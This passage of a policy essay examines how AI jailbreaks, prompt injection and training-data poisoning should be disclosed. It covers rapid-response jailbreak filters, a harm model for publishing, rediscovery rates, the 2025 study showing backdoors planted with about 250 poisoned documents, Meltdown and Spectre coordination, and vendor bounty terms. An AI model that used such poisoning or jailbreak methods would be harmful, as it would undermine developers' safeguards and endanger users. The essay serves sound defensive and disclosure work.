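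Only the last of these reasons is about whether anyone can fix the flaw. The other two are problems with running a reward scheme, and a company may have good reason not to pay for a report that it still wants. Google accepted that jailbreaks do real harm and planned to fund selected researchers to study them, but the dedicated AI reward programme it launched in October 2025 still left them out. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google did not consider such a programme "the right format" for problems with content. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs these reports to the feedback buttons in its products, which collect details that its safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

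Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's explanation that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. They also argue that developers have an interest in playing down the reports they receive. Developers grade the severity of reports themselves, and they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. A written record of a known risk might also help someone sue them for negligence. None of this shows that Google chose its position to avoid work, but it does mean that a finder should ask what a vendor has tried before accepting its word that a flaw is inherent.

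Peng and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, had already tested an approach like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. They used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that checked the user's input. Another language model wrote up to a thousand variations on as little as one successful example of each strategy, and the researchers retrained the filter on these variations and on harmless requests. Attacks that used the same strategy became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. When the researchers altered each strategy in ways the filter had not seen, to imitate an attacker adapting to the defence, the success rate still fell more than 15-fold. The filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often. Much of the improvement came from the variations. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12 percent of the time on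 average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set.

A jailbreak that gets past existing filters may still be fixable by updating a filter. In the tests for *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), existing filters stopped as few as 12 percent of jailbreaks of a type absent from their training data. A filter that flagged unfamiliar inputs and learned from them stopped all the tested attacks after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system that keeps adding to its knowledge of attacks, detected 93.9 percent of attacks from more than ten families. A researcher who tried a new jailbreak only on a filter that doesn't update might reasonably decide that the flaw had no fix and publish at once, since secrecy would seem to gain nothing. If two updates would have blocked the whole family, publishing would have given attackers a working method that a short private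 notice could have made useless.

These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower point that a report can lead to a quick and useful repair. They do not show that Google was wrong about jailbreaks in general, because someone can always invent a new family, and the filter must then be updated. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as the flaw. Blocking a known family can be quick, but making a model resist unseen families may well be the long-term research problem that Google describes.

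Peng and colleagues tested their method on altered attacks they had made themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design around it. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, and can then update the filter quickly. It works best when each failure does little harm, and they write that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could directly cause great harm. Somebody could copy instructions for a weapon before the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them.

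A finder can often test directly whether a flaw can be fixed. Transluce sometimes withholds some of the attack inputs it has found to check later whether the developer has fixed the broader problem. If the developer's change also stops the withheld inputs, it fixes at least part of that problem. If it stops only the reported inputs, the developer has probably blocked those examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

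## Estimating what publication gives attackers and defenders

A finder who has a fair idea of whether anyone can fix a flaw still has to judge whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. To make this judgement, Shevlane and Dafoe compare the harm that a publication makes easier with the harm it helps people prevent. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a publication that does badly in this comparison might still be worth making. They also advise comparing several ways of publishing, because a summary, a detailed paper and a working tool help different people.

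### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether each side would have the knowledge without publication. Publication gives attackers little if they would discover the flaw themselves or hear about it from each other, as some students did with master keys. Defenders may also know about the flaw already, but publication can alert them to a danger or give them an idea for a defence. An alert helps a lot when the flaw is one of many that could be hidden in a product, because defenders would not know where to look, but it helps little when a technology has one obvious misuse that everyone has thought of. Companies that have known about prompt injection since 2022 gain little from another warning that it exists, though a better way of measuring it might help them.

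To use a publication, attackers must also find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Blaze's paper seems to have left out very little, since a teenager made a master key from it, but other papers are useful only to someone with a laboratory. Work meant for defenders can also help attackers. The researchers who built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, also used it to detect them. When they discarded the articles it recognised, it was worse at detecting the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

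On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, and whether those people can find one. A solution is less likely if the weakness is part of a system's basic design, or if the attack is undetectable or can overwhelm any defence. They think AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and obtain money. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and nobody can release a patch for that habit. Software might recognise artificial voices, but using such software widely could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing and flagging ordinary conversations by mistake.

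The last factor is how hard it is to spread a solution, which depends on how many people have to act and how much each of them has to give up. The more harm a flaw could do, the greater the benefit or damage from publishing it.

### Attackers in the middle

Publication matters most to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

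The width of this band depends on what the finder publishes. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone able to apply it falls within the band. Ready-made attack code adds people with very little skill, because they can run it. One AI paper can therefore help several groups, since the idea is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, the code to people who could not have written it, and the trained model to people who could not have paid for the training.

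This weakens a common argument for publishing, that capable attackers such as intelligence agencies must already know about the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe object that this argument considers only the most capable attackers. The locksmiths' best argument was likewise about less capable attackers, the many ordinary key holders.

### A simple model

A short calculation shows how these factors combine. Let H be the expected harm if nobody publishes, and G the harm that publication adds if attackers would not otherwise learn of the flaw. Let q be the chance that they would learn of it anyway, p the chance that a defence results from publication, and c the share of affected systems that adopt it. The expected harm after publication is then:

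(H + (1 − q)G)(1 − pc)

The first bracket is the harm before any defence takes effect. Publication causes less of G when attackers are more likely to learn of the flaw anyway. The second bracket is the proportion of harm left once the defence, if there is one, protects the systems that adopt it.

The figures below are invented. In each case H is 100 and G is 40.

| Flaw | q | p | c | Harm after publication |
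|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that a vendor can patch | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Attack class with no fix | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 116.4 |
| Attack class with no fix, which attackers will probably learn of anyway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100.9 |

Publishing the patchable bug first raises the harm from 100 to 120, and the patch then removes 76 percent of the harm. Publishing the attack class is worse than silence because the defence removes only 3 percent. If attackers have a 90 percent chance of learning of the attack class anyway, publishing adds only 4 to the harm before any defence, and the result is almost the same as silence.

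Publication reduces harm only if pc is greater than (1 − q)G / (H + (1 − q)G). With q at 0.5, pc must exceed one sixth, so if 30 percent of systems would adopt a defence, the chance of finding one must be more than about 56 percent. With q at 0.9 and the same adoption rate, it must be more than about 13 percent. Whether publication reduces harm can therefore depend on how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw anyway, which is difficult to estimate.

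The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It compares publication only with silence. If the finder told the vendor privately and the vendor released the same patch, the harm from the patchable bug would be 24 instead of 28.8. The model also assumes that the defence arrives when attackers read the paper, but they may have months to use the flaw first. It keeps H at 100 when q rises, although harm without publication should be greater if attackers are likely to know already. A higher H would strengthen the case for warning people who can protect themselves. Finally, the model assumes that protecting 30 percent of systems prevents 30 percent of the harm, but attackers can move on to the other 70 percent.

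It also assumes that a defence works once someone has built it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents that tried to exploit and repair software flaws. The five test environments were built mostly around flaws that were not public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of them and lower in three. After a defending agent had stopped the original attack, another attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 checks. Some of those checks were on unfinished repairs and many came from the same sessions, so the figure is not a failure rate for patches in general. It is still a reason to set p at the chance that a defence will hold, which is lower than the chance that someone will write one.

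### Whether to count what others will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because most of it is already in print, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments from the decision.

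The invented figures show why. Suppose five laboratories each discover the attack class and have no fix for it. Each expects another to publish, so it sets q at 0.9, concludes that its own paper will add only 0.9 to the harm, and publishes. If q would have been 0.5 had all five kept quiet, together they have added 16.4 to the harm, though each believes it isn't responsible.

Some researchers took the opposite view in the debate over text-generating models that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, which OpenAI was holding back, partly to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. The Grover team also argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model. These arguments are largely about what attackers could do for themselves, which the framework already counts, so the exclusion is not a reason to reject them. However,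 the students' success is better evidence about skilled attackers than about the many who could not have repeated it.

A stronger objection is that the finder does not make decisions for the whole field. If another team is going to publish next month, silence protects people for a month at most, and a finder who ignores this will overestimate what silence achieves. By staying silent, the finder may also lose the chance to publish a more careful version with advice for defenders. The exclusion suits a journal or a professional body, which sets a rule for many people and can change what they do. It is less suitable for forecasting the effects of one person's decision.

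Still, a forecast that someone else will soon publish the same flaw is easy to abuse. A researcher who wants credit for the discovery has a motive to believe it, and rivals who reason this way make the forecast come true by publishing before each other. A reasonable compromise is to include another team's publication in the estimate only if there is specific evidence for it, such as a duplicate report to the same vendor. The finder may then be able to agree on a publication date with the other team.

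Shevlane and Dafoe go further than they need to in setting aside work that is already in print. Attackers can read that work whether or not the finder publishes, so leaving it out would overstate the harm the new paper does. Shevlane and Dafoe worry that a field can publish a dangerous method in small steps, each adding little to the last. They address this separately by recommending that researchers judge the whole family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. A finder can do that and still count what attackers already have.

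### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Researchers can't survey attackers about the flaws they keep secret, so they have measured rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. Two studies in 2017 produced very different rates.

Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and a colleague studied 207 vulnerabilities dating from 2002 to 2016. The flaws came from a private research group that stood in for a government's hackers. The slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, give a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year and an average life of 6.9 years before a flaw became public. CyberScoop reported that the rate was 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years.

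*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported on an earlier version of the paper, which gave rates of 15 to 20 percent within a year. The researchers lowered the figures for the two browsers after checking the records by hand and removing duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing tools and repeat reports from the same person.

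The studies' results probably differ largely because they examined different kinds of flaws. RAND looked at flaws that a skilled group had kept secret, while the Harvard data came from popular products that many people were searching for flaws, often for a reward. Neither study could count the flaws that attackers had found and kept secret. Hanno Böck, a security writer, objected that RAND could not know how many of its flaws others had found without seeing everyone else's collection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point, that RAND had measured how often flaws became public, and added that RAND's small collection might be unusual.

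For ordinary software before 2018, the measured rates suggest a much lower q than the 0.5 in the table, at least over one year. Finders and attackers now have AI systems that can search code, and maintainers report far more duplicates. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (March 2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the list was seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before". According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that people were finding the same things with the same tools and that anyone who finds a bug with AI should expect somebody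 else to have found it too.

Other maintainers had similar experiences. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue within its embargo period. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. In the same discussion, an AI vendor said that it had seen little evidence of duplicates and that a project it had sent a dozen or so reports had not called any of them duplicates. That is weak evidence, because overwhelmed maintainers may not reply. The maintainers' figures are also weak evidence, because they are impressions from a few projects, and nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with data from 2026.

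Maintainers have reason to treat a flaw as already public if a widely available model finds it when someone points it at public code, since attackers can do the same. This reasoning applies much less to a finding that took an expensive experiment. One participant in the discussion concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, which goes too far if two thirds of Samba's valid bugs still have only one finder.

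Attackers may not use a flaw even when they can read about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives figures for the first half of 2026 from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI (1.3 percent), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. G may therefore be small for a typical bug. But confirmed cases exclude attacks that nobody noticed, and an attack class that works on many products is more attractive to attackers than a typical bug.

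### The 2025 data-poisoning study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published a finding about poisoning, a weakness in language models that has no established fix. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, where anyone can post. Poisoning means planting text that will teach a model something harmful. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase.

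Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work reliably with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data.

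The researchers did not show a complete attack on a real product. Developers train models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic said nobody knew whether the pattern held for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

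Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might encourage attackers but published it because they had not demonstrated a complete attack, the attacks they used were already in the literature, and they did not release their code or data. They also wanted defenders to know about attacks previously thought impossible and to develop defences that work against a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. They thought the order of events helps the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

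Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the appeal to earlier literature as an argument for publication. Part of the finding was already available. For example, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al.) had reported that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. But nobody had shown that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as training data grows, which is what made the paper worth publishing. The case for publication therefore has to rest on the other reasons.

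Under the framework, the attackers' side is more worrying than the researchers suggest. Few attackers could afford to train 72 models, but many can write web pages, so the middle band is wide. Anthropic's point about access applies best to attackers who already control a lot of text. An earlier study succeeded by poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data, which would be about 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Someone who could place a few hundred pages but not hundreds of thousands learned from the paper that an attack might be worth trying. They would still have to get the pages into the data and make the backdoor survive later training.

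The case that publication helps defenders is stronger. Fairly few companies train the largest models, so a good defence would not need millions of people to install it, though it would not repair copies that people had already downloaded. One of those companies helped run the study. Others may have wrongly assumed that size protected their models, and a warning would be most valuable to them.

Whether publication will lead to a defence is the hardest thing to estimate. Developers can filter data before training, look for backdoors afterwards or continue training on clean text, but Souly and colleagues did not establish that any of these works reliably. Finding 250 documents among billions of tokens is difficult even for someone who knows they might be there. Filtering alone may not be enough, because the study also cites research in which a model learned hidden responses that never appeared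 in its training data.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that q is 0.2, because few attackers would have made the discovery themselves, and that 80 percent of systems would adopt a defence. If H is 100 and G is 40, publication reduces harm only if the chance of a defence is above about 30 percent. If G is 10, because the paper omits the hardest steps of a real attack, the chance only has to be above about 9 percent. Publishing the result without the code therefore looks reasonable to me, even if the researchers were too optimistic about how much poisoning favours the defender. The case for publishing would be much weaker if they had also shown how to make a harmful backdoor survive later training.

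## Telling developers and coordinators first

A finder who wants to report a flaw privately must decide whom to tell first. The choice is easy if one company makes the product and can change it. Art Manion, then CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but disclosure involving many vendors was not. Flaws with no ready fix often involve many vendors, because a class of attack usually affects several companies' products.

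### The possible first recipients

If the finder tells only one vendor, few people know about the flaw and there is only one timetable to agree on. The vendor can also test the report on its own product. But it may do nothing, or it may fix its own product and announce the patch while other companies' customers remain exposed. Manion said that the company where a flaw originates usually wants to announce its patch as soon as it is ready, even when other vendors have built the same component into their products.

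Telling every affected vendor avoids this but raises the risk of a leak. Manion described an order in which the finder first tells the companies that can remove the flaw or substantially mitigate it, usually the makers of the original component, and then the companies that build the component into something else. In rare cases the finder also tells large service providers and the organisations that keep the internet running, so that people can still download the patches. Vendors work at different speeds, and some refuse long embargoes on principle. Coordinators sometimes tell such vendors only shortly before publication, or not at all.

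A coordinator such as CERT/CC can reach vendors that the finder has never heard of, and it has no product to protect. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion of CERT/CC knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. That is CERT/CC's assessment of its own record, and there may be leaks that Manion didn't know about. But a coordinator can't write the fix, and it relies on vendors to answer its messages.

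When a flaw has no known fix, the vendor may have no better idea than the finder, so other researchers are worth telling early. They can check the result and may think of a mitigation. However, they cannot change the product, and some may be racing to publish the same thing. Drafts can also leak, as Blaze's draft on master keys did after he showed it to specialists he trusted.

### Meltdown and Spectre

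In 2017 several research groups independently found two related flaws in the processors of most computers. To avoid sitting idle, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A program can detect these traces by timing its own access to memory and use them to work out data it isn't allowed to read, such as passwords or encryption keys.

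Meltdown lets an application read the memory of the system it runs on, while Spectre tricks other applications into reading memory on the attacker's behalf, according to the discoverers' site, *Meltdown and Spectre*. Developers could largely block Meltdown by changing the operating system so that ordinary programs could not reach its memory. Spectre was a class of flaws that affected almost every desktop, server and smartphone. When the news broke, the security researcher Yuval Yarom said that Meltdown could be patched but that no such fix existed for Spectre, according to iTnews' *Critical chip flaw affects Intel, AMD and ARM*. Six months later, Manion told the Senate that updates mitigated some variants of the two flaws, but that fully resolving most variants would take newly designed processors.

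Horn, a member of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days, but the companies later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had allowed much longer because the flaws were so complex (SecurityWeek, *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*). The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. In the meantime Intel coordinated the work, and others learned of the flaws in stages. Most of the dates below come from *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, a talk by the Linux kernel maintainer Gleixner (2019).

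| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other vendors |
| October | Linux maintainers, who heard about part of Meltdown |
| 21 December | The same maintainers, who now heard about Spectre |
| Around Christmas | Developers of the BSD operating systems |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, along with CERT/CC and smaller cloud companies |

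The people who would write the Linux repairs were therefore among the last to hear. Gleixner recalled an assurance from August 2017: "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". Red Hat and SUSE, which both sell versions of Linux, learned of the flaws in September but were not allowed to discuss them with each other, and Intel assigned a separate team to each. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, pressed for the maintainers to be told around late October, and he said work on the kernel then sped up. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), published by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports on a conference panel that included Cook.

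The early patches helped reveal the secret. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them adding code that slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds accepting it when he would normally have objected. For Meltdown, the developers had a plausible cover story, that the code protected an unrelated security feature. They had none for Spectre, because an expert would have worked out most of the flaw from the words "speculative execution", the technical name for the processor's guessing. Outsiders realized that something serious was wrong, and the companies published on 3 January, six days early.

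Spectre repairs for Linux were in a bad state by then. Gleixner counted three competing sets of patches, "all broken", and described ten days of frantic work in which developers argued because they lacked information. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, told the panel that the secrecy had made the Spectre patches worse, and that some did not fix what they were supposed to. Spectre was also a harder problem than Meltdown, so secrecy was not the only cause. A long head start did not guarantee a good patch either. Microsoft had known for months, but its first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion listed several other faulty updates, including some that stopped computers with AMD processors from starting.

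Smaller cloud companies got no advance notice. Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same machine, so they are particularly exposed to flaws that let one program read another's data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known for months, according to Data Center Dynamics, while DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH and several other smaller firms learned from the news and then pooled their efforts. Katie McLaughlin, who worked for the website host Divio, told the panel that Divio had switched its customers' sites to read-only while it waited for fixes. Corbet worried that advance notice was becoming a competitive advantage for the largest firms.

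The panel disagreed about whether the embargo was worthwhile. Cook pointed out that it had held for six months, and that if the news had come out in July, nobody would have had a fix for months. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, thought intelligence agencies had probably learned of the flaws when the insiders did, by watching the insiders' channels. He would have told the whole community and let everyone work on repairs. Even if his guess about the agencies was right, the embargo still kept the flaws from the many attackers who could use a published method but could not spy on Intel.

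Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. That seems the fairest reading. The embargo gave the companies time, but they used part of it badly by keeping the Linux maintainers out. Manion would have included more vendors despite the greater risk of a leak, and he doubted that a secret this big could have lasted much longer anyway.

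### The Senate's complaint about the order of notice

On 11 July 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the two flaws. Its chairman, John Thune, said that no vendor had brought in CERT/CC and that only IBM had reported telling the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk (2018). Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, testified that Arm had also told the government, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. SecurityWeek, however, said Arm was one of the seven companies that had given no advance notice to CERT/CC or to US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. Kim's testimony and SecurityWeek's report could both be true if Arm told a different agency, but Thune's statement about IBM would still be wrong.

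The senators were angriest about who had heard before the government did. The Wall Street Journal first reported that Intel had told large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) repeated the report. Thune said that Huawei had also known, which he thought was "perhaps necessary" but worrying because of Huawei's ties to the Chinese state. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Security researchers said there was no evidence that anybody had misused the information, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*.

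Intel said it had meant to brief the government before 9 January but that the early publication had prevented it, Digital Trends reported. This means Intel had planned to leave the briefing until the last days of a seven-month embargo. Intel declined to testify at the hearing.

In a 2018 letter to CERT/CC, Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, also wrote that some companies have to test patches extensively before applying them, and that telling these companies late can significantly increase the risk (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018). This is a better argument for wide notice than the nationality of Intel's customers. A hospital or factory that first hears of a flaw on the day of publication still has weeks of testing ahead, however good the patch is.

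Some practices did change. When researchers found new variants in 2018, several companies told the government more than a month before publication. The Linux maintainers worked with hardware companies on three later processor flaws and asked for full information and an end to keeping vendors apart. Legal terms remained an obstacle because hardware companies wanted non-disclosure agreements. *Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the kernel's hardware security team cannot sign one because the kernel community is not a legal body. The team instead offers a memorandum of understanding, under which developers pledge to keep the secret until the embargo ends. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to that case and to future ones. Gleixner said that all the major companies had accepted this arrangement.

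### Where AI companies take reports

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may have nobody to report it to. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists in nine AI categories by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, the web, and platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reports). They found a policy or contact address for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw.

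Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- 46 vendors (17 percent) were "proactive", meaning that they made clear how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 simply added AI to their existing lists. Eight, including OpenAI, did not treat AI issues as part of the main programme but offered a separate channel for them, such as a form or an email address.
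- 115 vendors (44 percent) were "silent". They accepted security reports but had not updated their policies to cover AI.
- 103 vendors (39 percent) were "restrictive". Only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 were the companies with no channel.

The last label is a little harsh, since it groups a start-up that never wrote a policy with a company that turns reports away. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as the coding tool Cursor has done with prompt injection. The researchers also could not see private programmes or internal testing, so their counts describe only what a finder can learn from outside, which is still what matters to a stranger with a report to send. The companies that build the models did better than the rest, and only 8 percent had no reporting channel.

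A company that has a reporting channel may still reject the finding. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. Vendors that excluded some kind of AI flaw most often explained that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Only two said the reason was that patching was impossible, including OpenAI, which argued that such problems are not separate flaws it can fix directly. That is a fair description of an attack class, but it means that a company may exclude a finding because nobody knows how to fix it.

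Many AI products run on another company's model. The product's maker cannot retrain that model, and the finder may not know whose it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers either forward reports of flaws in the model to its owner or say which AI services they use. For a prompt injection, the finder often has reason to tell both companies, because each can apply defences that the other cannot.

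### The terms for reporting jailbreaks

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both handled jailbreaks that elicited help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through bug bounties that researchers had to apply to join. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. SpaceXAI directed reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

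Researchers may also fear legal trouble, because testing for dangerous answers breaks most developers' terms of use. Many security policies include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them.

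Researchers who joined either bounty had to sign an NDA with no end date. Anthropic's terms barred them from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Unlike a normal embargo, these terms may prevent researchers from ever disclosing their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this keeps governments and the public from finding out how often safeguards fail or how quickly developers respond.

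Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models. On one reading, the bounty NDAs do not clearly allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one developer to tell another. The first report may therefore limit who else the researcher can ever tell, much as Intel's separate teams kept Red Hat and SUSE from sharing information. Before joining any bounty, a researcher can reduce this risk by testing the jailbreak on other companies' models and telling every affected developer that has an open reporting channel.

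Developers usually do not publish the criteria they use to grade reports, and a jailbreak that one company rates as severe may barely interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. Even Gleave's FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

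Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since they work for organisations that search for such flaws and one of them was personally ignored. But they quote the contract terms, and Piao and colleagues also found that most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

The developers have a serious reason for secrecy, since attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. This reason can still apply after the fix, because attackers may learn from a blocked jailbreak how to build a similar one that works, or may be able to use it unchanged on downloaded copies of a model. Anthropic has also argued that well-paid, legitimate channels reduce the temptation to sell a jailbreak on the black market, and a company that pays for a finding will expect some control over it.

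A researcher could say that a universal jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how long the repair took without giving an attacker much help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that allow such a summary after a fix or a fixed period, and that always permit reports to governments and other affected developers. These changes would somewhat embarrass developers but would reduce protection only a little. Strict NDA terms may also reduce the number of reports. When OpenAI advertised a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most comments on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one user wrote that the work suited them but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments are not enough to tell how many skilled people stayed away.

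Transluce has written some of these points into its policy. If it believes a security vulnerability could affect other AI systems, it may tell their developers too. It may decline to give advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. It also acknowledges that an NDA signed in return for special access may prevent it from following the policy.

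### Routes that reach more than one company

Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, set up for its model Claude Fable 5 after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended. Anyone can report without signing an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think cyber reports get better terms because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Another explanation is that computer security already had habits of publication that weapons research lacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how many reports the channel has received.

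Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could get around the problem of the second developer, since the company that received a report could pass it on. It is unclear how much members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for this to be made public. Outside researchers cannot check whether a report reached the other companies, and developers that are not members do not benefit.

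Outsiders can report AI flaws through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released in July 2026. It passes reports into CERT/CC's existing process, so a finder can file one report and let CERT/CC contact the vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to engage. CERT/CC has decades of experience handling embargoes, but it cannot make a company accept that a jailbreak is a flaw.

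Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearing house to handle jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade their reports against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. The developers would pay the bounties. The clearing house would help researchers publish afterwards and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

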